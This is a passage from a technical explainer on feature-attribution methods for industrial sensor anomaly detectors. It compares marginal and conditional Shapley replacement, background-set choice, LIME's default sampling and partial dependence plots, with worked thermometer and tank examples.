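| **Attributions** | **(2, 0)** | **(20, −18)** | **(1, 1)** |

The 20 is the model's average output when thermometer 1 reads 2 and thermometer 2 takes values that average zero. The oil bath never produces such a disagreement, so the combination is off-distribution, meaning unlike anything the model saw in training. The attributions describe the formula correctly, since its coefficients are 10 and −9. But an engineer who concludes that thermometer 2 lowers the prediction by 18 learns nothing about any state the machine has been in.

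Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues show in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold* (2020) that this is a general problem. If readings obey a constraint such as $x_1-x_2=0$, adding any multiple of $x_1-x_2$ to a model doesn't change its output on real data. The second model here is the first plus $9(x_1-x_2)$. Redundant instruments, flow balances and corrected fan speeds create such constraints, at least approximately. Training may produce any of the equivalent formulas, which is one reason credit can move between correlated sensors when someone retrains a model.

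Frye and colleagues also produced the effect on purpose by training a neural network to predict income from census data, then training it further with a penalty for responding to a person's sex. The two versions made the same prediction for 98.5% of people. With marginal replacement, the average attribution for sex fell to zero after the further training, but with conditional replacement, the explanations of the two versions stayed similar. Marginal SHAP can likewise give a sensor in a plant zero attribution while other channels carry the same information into the model.

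A linear model at least extrapolates predictably, but a neural network can return almost anything for a combination of readings absent from its training data. These outputs count as much in the average as the sensible ones.

### A sensor the model never uses

Conditional replacement fails in a different way. The model is again $f=x_1$, but the thermometers now agree only approximately. Each reading follows a standard normal distribution, and the two have a correlation of 0.9. In this example, both thermometers read 2.

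With neither reading known, the expected output is 0. With thermometer 1 known, it is 2. If only thermometer 2 is known, the model still needs a value for $x_1$, and the expected value of $x_1$ given $x_2=2$ is $0.9\times2=1.8$. With both known, the output is 2. Averaging over the two orders in which the thermometers can join gives

$$\varphi_1=\tfrac12(2-0)+\tfrac12(2-1.8)=1.1\qquad\qquad\varphi_2=\tfrac12(1.8-0)+\tfrac12(2-2)=0.9$$

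Thermometer 2 receives almost half the credit, although a technician could unplug it without changing the output. Marginal replacement gives $(2,0)$, which correctly reflects what the model uses.

This does not violate the axiom that a player who never adds anything receives zero, as Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) explain in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*. The axiom applies to the game $v$, and in the conditional game thermometer 2 does add something, because its reading helps to predict that of the other thermometer. The axiom therefore does not guarantee that an input the model $f$ ignores will receive zero.

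A fault in a sensor that the model ignores also changes the attributions. If thermometer 2 breaks and reads −2, the expected output given that reading alone becomes −1.8, and the attributions change to 2.9 and −0.9, even though the model's output is still 2.

*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) points out a further problem with adding a redundant sensor. Suppose the data also include an exact copy of thermometer 2, which the model ignores as well. Thermometer 1 now joins first in only a third of the orders. In the rest, it follows at least one sensor that has already nearly revealed its value, so it adds just 0.2. Its attribution falls to $\tfrac13\times2+\tfrac23\times0.2=0.8$, and the two unused sensors receive 0.6 each, which together is more than the only sensor the model uses. Treating the copies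 as one player restores 1.1 and 0.9, so anyone who uses conditional replacement has to choose carefully which channels to include and which to group.

### Which replacement is right

Janzing and colleagues defend marginal replacement by distinguishing a property of the real object from the number that enters the algorithm. Oil temperature and vibration may have a common cause in the machine, but the algorithm receives them as separate numbers, and someone could overwrite either one. To measure an input's effect on the output, one sets it to a value and lets the other inputs vary as they normally do. In Judea Pearl's theory of causation this is an intervention, which cuts the link between the input and whatever usually determines it. The expected output after such an intervention is exactly $v_{\text{marg}}$. On this view, the independence assumption that Lundberg and Lee adopted as a shortcut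 gives the right answer, and replacing it with better conditional estimates is a mistake.

Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019) argue in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent* that the value of a coalition should be the best available prediction of the model's output given only the coalition's readings. If "best" means the smallest expected squared error, that prediction is $v_{\text{cond}}$. In their test of a linear model with three normally distributed inputs, ordinary Kernel SHAP was less accurate than all their conditional estimators once the correlation exceeded 0.05.

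Both groups' experiments are less informative than they look, because each group measured the other's preferred method against its own definition of the truth. Aas and colleagues used the conditional Shapley values, while Janzing and colleagues tested linear functions and used the marginal answer, $\beta_i(x_i-\mu_i)$.

An experiment by Frye and colleagues is more useful because they constructed the data so that the correct explanation is known. They simulated 20 sensors that all give noisy readings of one hidden state, either 0 or 1. In 1% of the rows, the first five sensors gave readings of the opposite state. An isolation forest, an anomaly detector made of decision trees, separated these rows from the normal ones perfectly, so a correct explanation of an alarm should give those five sensors the highest attributions. With marginal replacement, a quarter of the explanations failed to do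 this at the lowest noise level and two-thirds at the highest. Far fewer failed with conditional replacement.

Frye and colleagues traced these errors to the replacement itself. If the kept readings come from state 0 and the replacement values come from a row in state 1, the mixture looks abnormal even when every kept sensor is working. For example, a detector might score the two identical thermometers by $(x_1-x_2)^2$. When both read 2, the score is 0. If one stays at 2 and the other takes values from the recording, with mean 0 and variance 1, the replacement alone raises the average score to $2^2+1=5$.

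This matters especially for anomaly detectors, which are designed to give high scores to unfamiliar combinations of readings. The experiment is good evidence against using marginal replacement to explain alarms about broken correlations. It is weaker evidence that conditional replacement will work in a plant, because Frye and colleagues knew the exact distributions to draw replacement values from.

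Chen and colleagues argue that the right choice depends on whether an explanation is meant to be "true to the model" or "true to the data". To illustrate the first purpose, they trained a model to predict loan defaults, ranked each applicant's inputs by attribution and reset the inputs to their averages in that order. The predicted risk fell much faster with the marginal ranking. This result is almost guaranteed because their model's log odds are linear, so marginal SHAP ranks inputs by how much such a reset changes the prediction. But a rejected applicant does need to know how much changing each input would change the prediction.

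For the second purpose, they simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes and fitted a sparse linear model, which tends to keep one gene from a correlated group and drop the others. The conditional ranking recovered more of the 40 genes because it also assigned importance to the dropped ones. Chen and colleagues then got a similar improvement without conditional replacement by fitting a linear model that spreads its coefficients over correlated inputs. This model took seconds to fit, while preparing the conditional calculation took six hours on a laptop.

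Marginal replacement shows an engineer which channels the model uses, whether it relies on an instrument due for removal, and which signal could change the output if a faulty gateway altered it. Conditional replacement shows how far knowing only one reading, such as a pressure, would move the expected prediction. This helps when engineers use the model to learn which instruments reflect wear, including instruments the model does not use directly. Neither method identifies the part that failed, because the model's inputs are measurements and both value functions describe only the model's output.

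Kumar and colleagues doubt that either choice is satisfactory. Marginal explanations depend on how the model extrapolates, while conditional explanations depend on a second model of the data and on the list of channels. They also see the need for causal reasoning as a complication.

*Causal Shapley Values* (2020) proposes a third option, which draws the absent values as they would be if someone physically set the kept ones. With two inputs, the result depends on why they are correlated. If they share a cause, as two thermometers in one oil bath do, setting one leaves the other unchanged and the result equals the marginal one. If each influences the other in a cycle, the result equals the conditional one. If one drives the other, only the upstream input can gain credit through the downstream one. This matches how engineers think about a process, but it requires a causal diagram, and a plant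 full of control loops has many cycles.

Changing the inputs can sometimes avoid the choice. Chen and colleagues suggest expressing a model in terms of independent underlying factors. For the identical thermometers, these could be the mean $m$ and the difference $d=x_1-x_2$, which turn the two models into $m+0.5d$ and $m+9.5d$. With both thermometers at 2, marginal SHAP gives 2 to the mean and 0 to the difference for both models. The large coefficient on $d$ is still visible in the formula, and it affects an explanation only when the thermometers disagree. Treating both thermometers as a single player also gives the pair 2 in both models. Neither remedy requires a conditional distribution, so both are good to try first when the redundancy is known.

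### Estimating conditional replacements

Conditional replacement requires the distribution of the absent sensors given each set of kept readings. With $d$ players there are $2^d$ coalitions, each with its own conditional distribution. *A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values* (2023) describes having to model the conditional expectations as a disadvantage of the approach.

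**Gaussian estimates.** Aas and colleagues' simplest method treats all the inputs as jointly normal. The absent readings then have the conditional mean

$$\mu_{\bar S\mid S}=\mu_{\bar S}+\Sigma_{\bar SS}\,\Sigma_{SS}^{-1}\,(x_S-\mu_S)$$

where $\mu$ contains the means and $\Sigma$ the variances and covariances. For the approximate thermometers this is $0+0.9\times1^{-1}\times(2-0)=1.8$, as before. A similar formula gives the conditional spread, and the method draws replacement values from the resulting distribution. A variant, the Gaussian copula, keeps each input's real distribution and uses the normal one only for the dependence between them.

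These formulas suit continuous readings whose relations are roughly linear. They can set an on/off valve to 0.7, and they mix regimes in which a correlation has different signs. They can also require more data than is available. For a 50-step SWaT window of 2,550 readings, $\Sigma$ has about 3.25 million distinct entries, but the seven days of normal data provide only about 12,000 non-overlapping windows. The inverse $\Sigma_{SS}^{-1}$ also does not exist if a kept channel never changes or exactly copies another, as some plant channels do.

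**Nearest neighbours.** Another of their estimators makes no assumption about the shape of the distribution. It measures the distance $D$ from each stored example to the current input, using only the kept sensors and allowing for their correlations, and gives the example a weight of $\exp(-D^2/2\sigma^2)$. It then takes the absent values from the closest examples and averages the model's outputs using these weights. If $\sigma$ is very large, all examples count equally and the method becomes ordinary Kernel SHAP, while a very small $\sigma$ makes the result depend on a few examples.

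Filling in absent inputs from similar stored examples worked well in Aas and colleagues' experiments when the coalition contained up to about three inputs. With more, the normal and copula methods did better, since hardly any stored example is close to the current input on many inputs at once. They therefore combined the two approaches, using neighbours for small coalitions and a normal distribution or copula for larger ones. Most coalitions in a sensor window have far more than three inputs, so the combined method relies almost entirely on the assumption of normality.

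**Generative models.** Frye and colleagues trained a variational autoencoder, a neural network whose encoder compresses examples into a few hidden variables and whose decoder generates new examples from them. A second encoder is trained to infer the hidden variables from an incomplete input, and the decoder then fills in the missing part with plausible values. The same network can be reused for every model trained on the same plant's data.

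They also proposed a method that avoids generating values. A substitute model receives inputs with random parts masked and learns to predict the original model's output for the complete input. Training minimises the squared error, so the substitute learns the conditional expectation directly. On measurements of shellfish, which are tightly correlated, the mean squared error in predicting the full output was 0.020 for the substitute, 0.029 for the generated values and 0.065 for marginal replacement. The substitute also needed about a tenth as many model queries as the autoencoder. However, engineers have to train a new substitute whenever they change the monitoring model.

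Tree SHAP, a fast version of SHAP for tree models such as random forests, does not reliably solve the problem. One of its settings estimates conditional expectations from the share of training examples that follow each branch. In Frye and colleagues' comparison, its attributions still roughly followed the marginal ones, and Aas and colleagues found that it could be very inaccurate with dependent inputs.

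All of these estimators learn from recorded data, but alarms concern readings that don't appear in the normal data. Takeishi and Kawahara (2020) consider it unrealistic to approximate a conditional distribution in the presence of an anomaly (*On Anomaly Interpretation via Shapley Values*). If one thermometer reads 2 and its twin reads −2, the normal data has no examples of what a third sensor should read. A Gaussian formula will still return a number, but only by extrapolating.

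Their alternative is designed for anomaly scores. It keeps the coalition's readings fixed and adjusts the absent ones to make the score as low as possible near the original input. The coalition's value is the score that remains. For the detector $(x_1-x_2)^2$ with readings of 2 and −2, either thermometer alone has a value of 0, because the other reading can be adjusted to match it. Together they have a value of 16, and each receives 8. The equal split is sensible because we can't tell from the disagreement alone which thermometer is wrong.

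Running a separate minimisation for every coalition would take too long, so Takeishi and Kawahara run one with no sensor fixed and one with each sensor fixed on its own. For larger coalitions, they average these solutions. They consider this practical for 100 to 500 inputs. A window with 2,550 readings is well beyond that range unless the players are groups of readings and the optimisation is adapted to those groups.

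### Retrieving similar normal windows

Mishra, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Attribution for Root Cause Analysis in Time-Series Anomaly Detection*, avoid most of the coalitions. They replace one sensor at a time, over the whole window, with its readings from normal periods when the rest of the plant looked much as it does now. The method has four steps:

1. For sensor $j$, set its own readings aside and describe the window by the remaining sensors.
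2. Search the normal recording for the $K$ windows whose remaining sensors are most similar. Mishra and colleagues use $K=3$.
3. Put sensor $j$'s readings from each of these windows into the current window and query the detector.
4. Average how much the anomaly score falls.

Writing $x_j$ for the readings of sensor $j$, $x_{-j}$ for all the others and $\mathcal N_j$ for the retrieved windows, the attribution is

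$$\hat\varphi_j=\frac1K\sum_{x'\in\mathcal N_j}\bigl[f(x)-f(x_{-j},x'_j)\bigr]$$

The search is the difficult part because distance in the raw data counts every reading equally, so harmless fluctuations in dozens of channels can hide a real similarity. Mishra and colleagues therefore compress each window first, either to eight numbers with a variational autoencoder or to ten with UMAP, a method designed to keep neighbouring points together. Searching the compressed data gave better explanations than searching the raw data. In tests on SWaT, the method found the attacked devices more often than Kernel SHAP or ShaTS.

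They also derive a limit on how far marginal and conditional attributions can differ when one sensor is replaced:

$$\bigl|\varphi_j^{\text{cond}}-\varphi_j^{\text{marg}}\bigr|\;\le\;L\cdot W_1\bigl(p(x_j\mid x_{-j}),\,p(x_j)\bigr)$$

$L$ is the detector's greatest sensitivity to sensor $j$, so moving that sensor's readings by a distance $\delta$ changes the score by at most $L\delta$. $W_1$ is the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance that one distribution's values must move to turn it into the other. The bound follows from subtracting one attribution from the other, which cancels the original score $f(x)$ and leaves the difference between the detector's average output for conditional and for marginal replacement values. Moving one set of values onto the other takes an average distance of $W_1$, and each unit of distance changes the output by at most $L$.

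The approximate thermometers come very close to this limit. For $f=x_1$, the sensitivity is 1. Given that thermometer 2 reads 2, $x_1$ has a conditional mean of 1.8 and variance of 0.19, compared with a marginal mean of 0 and variance of 1. The Wasserstein distance between the two distributions is about 1.80. Marginal replacement lowers the output from 2 to 0 on average, so the attribution is 2. Conditional replacement lowers it to 1.8 on average, so the attribution is 0.2, which is 1.8 less than under marginal replacement.

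The bound shows that the choice matters when the other sensors carry a lot of information about the one being replaced and the detector responds strongly to it. It is harder to use for a numerical estimate, because a neural network's $L$ may be unknown or very large, and a squared-error score has no finite $L$ unless the readings stay within a fixed range. The inequality is also symmetric, so it cannot show which attribution is right, although Mishra and colleagues call the gap a bias of marginal replacement. Finally, the bound assumes the exact conditional distribution, which three retrieved windows only approximate.

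These attributions are not Shapley values and need not add up to the alarm score. A sensor that the model ignores always receives zero, because replacing it changes nothing, whereas conditional SHAP can give it a nonzero value. However, the method misses causes when each is sufficient on its own. If either of two high readings is enough to trigger an alarm, replacing one leaves the alarm on, so both receive zero. Shapley values would give each reading half the credit.

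Retrieval also works best when most of the plant still looks normal. After a controller responds to a false tank level, the pump, the flow and the next tank may all be in unusual states. The nearest normal windows may then be far away, and the replacement readings may not fit the plant's current state. It makes sense to explain the first alarm windows before later ones, and to record the distance to the retrieved windows as a warning.

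### Choosing the background set

The stored examples determine which readings count as ordinary, whichever replacement an engineer uses. The most common mistake is probably sampling these examples at random from the full history of a machine with several operating regimes.

Suppose a model estimates wear from pressure A at sea level and from pressure B at altitude. Both pressures average zero and now read 2. The engine is at sea level, so the model uses only A and outputs 2. Half the background examples come from altitude, and for simplicity the three inputs are independent. When the altitude setting is absent, SHAP fills it in from the background examples, so the model uses B in half the draws. Adding B therefore raises the average output by 1 if the altitude setting is still absent and by 0 if it is already present. B's attribution is the average, 0.5, while A receives 1.5 and the altitude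 setting receives 0. A technician might then inspect sensor B, although it had no effect on the estimate.

Amoukou and Brunel (2026) prove in *Regional Explanations* that this can happen in any model that uses different linear formulas in different regions, a class that includes many neural networks. Conditional replacement does not prevent it here because the inputs are independent, which makes conditional and marginal replacement the same. Taking the background set only from sea-level flights does prevent it, and A then receives 2 and B receives 0. The resulting explanation shows why this reading is unusual for its regime, but not whether the regime contributed, because the altitude setting never varies within that set and so always receives zero. An engineer who suspects the operating point should compute a second explanation with a background set that mixes regimes.

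Mishra and colleagues observed something similar in sensor data. Their heatmap showed several false leads when they compared an alarm with randomly chosen normal windows, but highlighted a single sensor when they chose normal windows that matched the current state. The mechanism is the same, although this is only one illustrative case.

Even a small amount of start-up data can distort explanations. If a plant spends the first six hours of a seven-day recording filling its tanks, start-up makes up 3.6% of the data. Suppose part of an alarm score is the squared distance of a tank level from normal, in standard deviations. Ordinary examples contribute 1 on average, but start-up examples, with the tank 10 standard deviations low, contribute 100. The background average rises from 1 to about 4.5. During an alarm that began elsewhere, a tank at exactly its normal level then receives −4.5 instead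 of −1, as if it were strongly suppressing the alarm. For explaining alarms in steady operation, it is best to remove start-ups, shutdowns and maintenance periods from the background set. For an alarm during start-up, the background set should instead contain examples from the same phase of earlier start-ups.

Some engineers replace the background set with a single reference input, most often zeros or the training mean. In physical units, zeros may describe a stopped machine with no pressure, while in standardised data they are the mean. The mean may describe a state that never occurs. A valve that can only be open or shut, and is open half the time, has an average position of 0.5. The average of six flight conditions may match none of them. Averaging many vibration windows produces an almost flat line because peaks and troughs cancel, and a detector may score a running machine without vibration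 as highly abnormal.

A real window from steady operation is a better reference than any of these, and several windows from the right regime are better than one. Sarpong and Commey ask studies to report the reference and the value function along with the attributions, and a maintenance record should include all three.

Engineers can also test directly whether the replacement values create anomalies, using a check based on Frye and colleagues' comparison of outputs. They take a few windows from normal operation, generate the altered inputs that SHAP would use to explain them, and score those inputs with the detector. The original windows raise no alarm, so if many of the altered ones do, the replacements are the cause.

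## Running LIME on a sensor window

Ribeiro's LIME package includes an explainer for models that take windows as input. It flattens the window into one row and passes that row to the package's method for tables. For Fung and colleagues' 50-step SWaT window, the row has 2,550 columns. Many of the problems that follow come from default settings designed for ordinary tables.

### The calculation step by step

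The package's documentation lists the defaults. Two copies of the code show what they do: Hugging Face's *lime tabular*, which contains the module for tables, and a copy of most of the repository on uithub. The calculation has six steps:

1. Divide each column's recorded values at the quartiles, which gives four bins with about a quarter of the data in each.
2. Generate 4,999 altered copies of the window. For every column of every copy, pick a bin at random, then draw a value from a normal distribution with that bin's mean and spread, cut off at the bin's edges.
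3. Code each copy as a row of ones and zeros, with a one wherever the column is in the same bin as in the original window. The original itself is a row of ones.
4. Weight each copy by its closeness to the original.
5. Fit a linear model to all the columns and keep the ten with the largest coefficients.
6. Fit a second linear model to those ten. Its coefficients are the explanation.

If $m$ of the $n$ columns have left their bins, the weight in step 4 is

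$$\pi=\exp\!\left(-\frac{m}{2\nu^2}\right),\qquad \nu=0.75\sqrt{n}$$

where $\nu$ is the kernel width. Both fits use ridge regression, which penalises large coefficients, but Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*, found that the default penalty makes virtually no difference with 5,000 samples.

Step 5 changes if the analyst asks for six columns or fewer. The package then adds one column at a time, trying every remaining column at each step, so choosing six from 2,550 takes 15,285 regressions. Those six may not be the first six of the usual ten.

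### Readings that only stay in their bin

In the on/off form of LIME described earlier, a player that stays on keeps its observed value, but in the package's default it only has to stay in the same quarter of the recorded data. Suppose a tank's level was between 500 and 800 mm throughout normal operation, with the top quarter above 700 mm, and a false reading of 1,100 mm sets off an alarm. The copies that "keep" this reading contain values between 700 and 800 mm. The 1,100 mm appears only in the original window, which has a one in every column and so cannot be used to tell which reading caused the alarm. The default therefore never tests the abnormal value separately, so it is a poor choice for explaining alarms about readings outside the normal range. Garreau and von Luxburg's theory does not cover such readings.

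Quartiles also work badly for on/off valves. If a valve is open, coded as 1, for more than three quarters of the recording, all three quartiles equal 1 and both positions fall into the same bin. The column's coefficient is then zero, however the model uses it. The copies also contain valve positions such as 0.7. If a channel never changes, the code on uithub replaces its value with zero, even if the recorded value was 5. Declaring on/off and constant channels as categorical avoids these problems, because the package then draws only values from the recording. In a flattened window, this means listing all 50 columns of each such channel.

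### A window no plant could produce

The package samples each column separately. Garreau and von Luxburg point out that the samples don't preserve even a strong correlation between two columns. In a flattened window, this removes the relations between sensors and each sensor's relation to its own past.

Suppose a tank is filling through an open valve at 19 litres a minute, and its level rises by a fraction of a millimetre each second. Four consecutive seconds in an altered copy could look like this:

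| Second | Level (mm) | Inlet valve | Inflow (litres per minute) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 540 | Open | 0 |
| 2 | 785 | Closed | 19 |
| 3 | 610 | Closed | 18 |
| 4 | 770 | Open | 2 |

The level rises by 245 mm between the first two seconds. If the tank's floor measures one square metre, this rise takes 245 litres of water, but the inflow supplies about a third of a litre per second. Water also flows through a closed valve. The other channels jump in the same way for all 50 steps.

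García-García and colleagues make the same criticism of LIME on economic series, where its random changes break autocorrelation. They also ask whether "local" should mean neighbouring points in time or moments with a similar past. The package uses neither definition and only counts matching bins. An anomaly detector would probably raise an alarm for nearly every randomly altered copy. The linear model then describes which readings make these copies slightly more or less abnormal, which may have little to do with the alarm being explained.

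### Why the fit is hardly local

The weights are meant to keep the fit close to the original window. But each column leaves its bin with a probability of about three quarters, so an average copy changes 1,912.5 of the 2,550 columns. The default width is $0.75\sqrt{2550}\approx37.9$, which gives a typical weight of

$$\exp\!\left(-\frac{0.75\times2550}{2\times0.75^2\times2550}\right)=\exp\!\left(-\tfrac23\right)\approx0.51$$

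The number of changed columns varies little, with a standard deviation of only 22, so about 95% of the copies have weights between 0.506 and 0.521. Giving every sample nearly the same weight is almost the same as using no weights. Garreau and von Luxburg reach this conclusion for large widths in general. (They print the default as $\sqrt{0.75n}$, which would make the typical weight 0.61, but the code has $0.75\sqrt n$.)

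A narrower kernel does not solve the problem:

| Kernel width | Weight of a typical copy | Total weight of all copies | Columns still in their bins, weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 37.9 (default) | 0.51 | 2,567 | 25.0% |
| 20 | 0.09 | 458 | 25.0% |
| 10 | 0.00007 | 0.35 | 25.1% |
| 5 | $3\times10^{-17}$ | $10^{-13}$ | 25.4% |

A narrow kernel has no nearby copies to weight heavily, because even the closest of the 4,999 typically differs from the original window in about 1,830 columns. At a kernel width of 10, the copies' weights add up to less than 1, which is always the weight of the original window. At a width of 5, the ridge penalty shrinks the coefficients almost to zero.

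With fewer columns, the width does change the explanation, sometimes for the worse. Garreau and von Luxburg found a coefficient that changed sign as they varied the width for a model trained on wine data. When Amoukou and Brunel halved the width for a random forest trained on credit data with 20 columns, 20% of the coefficients changed sign. The documentation of ELI5, another explanation library, also warns that neighbourhoods of different sizes can give opposite explanations. Garreau and von Luxburg recommend a large width to avoid this and consider the default satisfactory. That is sensible advice for getting stable coefficients, but on a sensor window a width that large makes the explanation no longer local.

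### Too few samples for 2,550 coefficients

Step 5 has to estimate 2,550 coefficients from 5,000 samples, which leaves fewer than two samples per coefficient. Suppose the model's output varies across the copies with a standard deviation of 1, for reasons that a linear fit cannot represent. Each coefficient then has a standard error of roughly

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{(5000-2550)\times\frac14\times\frac34}}\approx0.047$$

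Even if no reading had any effect, about ten of the 2,550 estimates would be more than 2.9 standard errors (about 0.13) from zero by chance. The package lists ten columns by default, so the whole list could be noise.

Weak effects spread over many readings are therefore easy to miss. In the earlier example of a detector that responds to a tank's average level, each of the 50 readings added only 0.01. Increasing the number of samples to 50,000 lowers the chance threshold from 0.13 to about 0.03, which is still about three times what each reading added. Random sampling also makes the list vary from run to run.

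### What the coefficients measure

Garreau and von Luxburg derived the values that LIME's coefficients approach as the number of samples grows. With equal weights and four bins, the coefficient of column $j$ is

$$\beta_j=\tfrac43\Bigl(\mathbb E\bigl[f\mid j\text{ in its observed bin}\bigr]-\mathbb E[f]\Bigr)$$

The average over all samples is one quarter the average with column $j$ in its observed bin and three quarters the average with it elsewhere. Substituting this gives a simpler form:

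$$\beta_j=\mathbb E\bigl[f\mid j\text{ in its observed bin}\bigr]-\mathbb E\bigl[f\mid j\text{ in another bin}\bigr]$$

This formula does not include the other 2,549 readings in the window. If a pressure falls into the same quarter of its range in two alarms, it gets the same coefficient in both, apart from sampling noise, even if one alarm occurs at full load and the other at idle. The result is closer to a summary of the model's behaviour over the whole recording than to an explanation of one window.

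Amoukou and Brunel's experiments show how this affects models with operating regimes. Their simplest model adds inputs 1 and 2 when input 6 is zero or below, and inputs 3 and 4 when it is above zero. All the inputs are independent, and an explanation should give the highest attributions to the two inputs in use. LIME's two highest attributions matched them only 53% of the time. LOCO, which measures how much predictions worsen without an input and gives the same attributions for every observation, scored 50%. On two more complicated models, LIME scored 43% and 44%, below LOCO's 50%.

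The default width accounts for most of this. With six columns, moving one column out of its bin multiplies a copy's weight by 0.86. Copies in the correct regime therefore have 52% of the total weight, and copies in the wrong regime have 48%. Inputs 1 and 2 get only slightly more credit than inputs 3 and 4 for the same change. With 2,550 columns, changing one column barely affects the weight, so the split would be almost even.

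Amoukou and Brunel propose grouping recorded examples in which the same inputs matter, then measuring importance within each group. Their method, R-LOCO, found 97% of the important inputs in the simplest model and 67% in the most complicated one. It needs only recorded inputs and predictions, so it doesn't query the model on impossible windows. But it measures how much worse a model does without an input. Leaving out one of two redundant gauges hardly affects the model's performance, so both could appear unimportant.

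Theory also supports some of LIME's results. Columns that the model ignores get a coefficient of zero, apart from sampling noise. For a linear model with coefficients $\lambda_j$, Garreau and von Luxburg show that

$$\beta_j=\lambda_j\,\bigl(\text{mean of the observed bin}-\text{average of the other bins' means}\bigr)$$

This depends on the bins but not on the kernel width. Suppose a sensor's readings are spread evenly between −10 and 10, and it now reads 1. With four bins, the observed bin has a mean of 2.5 and the others average −0.83, so the coefficient is $3.33\lambda_j$. With five bins, the observed bin is centred on zero and the others also average zero, so the coefficient is zero however much the model relies on the sensor. *Explaining the Explainer* (2020), an earlier analysis of a simplified LIME by the same researchers, showed that changing a parameter can make important inputs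 disappear from the explanation. It also showed that the fitted linear model generally does not match the original model exactly, even locally.

### Collinearity disappears from the fit, but not from the machine

A regression cannot easily separate the effects of inputs that move together, a problem called collinearity. The 2,550 columns are correlated in the real sensor data, but LIME samples them independently, so collinearity does not ruin its linear fit. However, the coefficients then describe a machine whose sensors are unrelated to one another.

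Suppose the readings of the two identical thermometers are spread evenly between −10 and 10, and both now read 8. With four bins and independent sampling, LIME gives them coefficients of 10 and 0 for $f=x_1$, and 100 and −90 for $f=10x_1-9x_2$. Marginal SHAP gives the same pattern.

If the copies instead keep the thermometers equal, the two columns of ones and zeros are identical. The data then determine only the sum of the coefficients, which is 10 for both models. Ridge regression splits the sum evenly, so each thermometer gets 5, as under conditional SHAP.

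Nearly identical sensors make LIME's linear fit less precise. If two columns have a correlation of 0.99, the standard errors of their coefficients are about seven times as large as they would be if the columns were uncorrelated. In a flattened window, 50 readings of a slowly changing tank level become 50 almost identical columns. Realistic sampling preserves that correlation, so it can make the ranking of individual readings meaningless. LIME works better when each sensor, or each group of redundant sensors, is treated as one feature.

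### Remedies and their limits

**The analyst can use fewer columns.** If each of the 51 channels is one column, 5,000 samples are plenty. The analyst then needs a short function that turns each row of ones and zeros back into a full window, because the package's window explainer always flattens the window. Using fewer columns does not make the fit local, because the number of columns cancels out of the weight calculation. A typical copy would still have a weight of 0.51 with 51 quartile-binned columns.

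Changing fewer features in each copy is more effective than narrowing the kernel. The LIME package already does something similar for text by choosing at random how many words to remove, from one to all of them, so some copies stay close to the original. For sensor data, an analyst could replace between one and five of the 51 channels in each copy. The fit then describes how the model responds to small changes and can miss a fault that shows only when many channels change together.

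The LIME package has an option to sample around the observed window by adding noise to its readings, which keeps the copies centred on an abnormal value. The option works only when binning is off, but the package gives no warning if binning is on. The window explainer doesn't offer the option, so to use it the analyst has to flatten the data and use the ordinary explainer for tables.

The noise is also large, with the same standard deviation as the column has across the whole training set. If all 2,550 columns are continuous, the typical weight is 0.41, and again almost every copy has nearly the same weight. Adding noise to each reading separately still breaks autocorrelation. Making the noise smaller requires changing the code, and a tree model may then give the same output for every copy because none crosses a split threshold.

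Turning off binning also changes how the package chooses its ten columns. The package then multiplies each coefficient by the column's current distance from its mean, in standard deviations. A sensor at its mean gets a product of zero and is left out, even if the model is extremely sensitive to it.

An analyst can make the changes more realistic by replacing a sensor's readings with a stretch from a similar normal window, as Mishra and colleagues do. This preserves the sensor's autocorrelation and, if the match is good, most of its relations to other sensors. ELI5 can draw samples by kernel density estimation, which in effect picks a stored example and adds a little noise. The LIME repository lists "some form of conditional sampling" as a planned feature, but LIME still samples features independently by default. Realistic changes also bring back collinearity.

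Many variants of LIME change other parts of the method. *Which LIME should I trust?* (2025) covers C-LIME, which aims for consistency in health-risk predictions from time series, and BMB-LIME, which models local nonlinearity and uncertainty. A more flexible local model may fit the outputs better, but if LIME's perturbed copies of the window could not occur, it still describes the predictor's behavior on impossible data.

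**A LIME explanation should include how well the linear model fits.** The package returns both $R^2$ (the share of the weighted variation in the output that the linear model explains) and the linear model's prediction for the original window. An engineer should compare that prediction with the detector's real output. If the detector's score is 40 and the linear model predicts 3, the ten coefficients do not explain the alarm.

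The package calculates $R^2$ on the samples it used to fit the linear model, so the score is too high. With all 2,550 columns kept, even pure noise gives an $R^2$ of about 0.51. Scoring the linear model on newly generated altered copies of the window corrects this. A high score still shows only that the linear model fits the altered copies, so the engineer also needs to check whether those copies resemble anything the machine produces.

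## Plotting the effect of one sensor: partial dependence and its alternatives

An engineer who wants to know how a model responds to compressor pressure in general, not just in one window, needs a curve rather than a list of attributions. The usual choice is partial dependence, which sets the sensor to one grid value in every stored row, averages the model's outputs, and repeats this for each grid value. Like marginal SHAP, it pairs each value with other sensors' readings from unrelated moments, so the curve can have the wrong shape when sensors are correlated.

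### A U-shaped plot of a rising output

Suppose two sensors always agree and take the values 1 to 4, so the stored rows are (1,1), (2,2), (3,3) and (4,4). The model returns $x_1+x_2$ when the sensors differ by at most 1. It had no training data for larger differences, and there it returns 100. The plot for sensor 1 requires 16 queries, and the average of each column is one point on the curve:

| Stored reading of sensor 2 | Sensor 1 set to 1 | Set to 2 | Set to 3 | Set to 4 |
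|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 100 |
| 3 | 100 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| 4 | 100 | 100 | 7 | 8 |
| **Partial dependence** | **51.25** | **28** | **29.5** | **53.75** |
| **Output on recorded rows** | **2** | **4** | **6** | **8** |

The plot is U-shaped, although the output on real data rises steadily. An engineer would wrongly conclude that low readings of sensor 1 raise the output. Only the four queries on the diagonal match recorded rows. Six more are one step off the diagonal, and the other six return 100 and produce the U shape.

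The problem is easy to see here because the curve's lowest point is far above any output on recorded data. It is harder to see with regression trees, because each of their predictions is an average of training outcomes. In a region without data, they return a plausible value based on data from another region.

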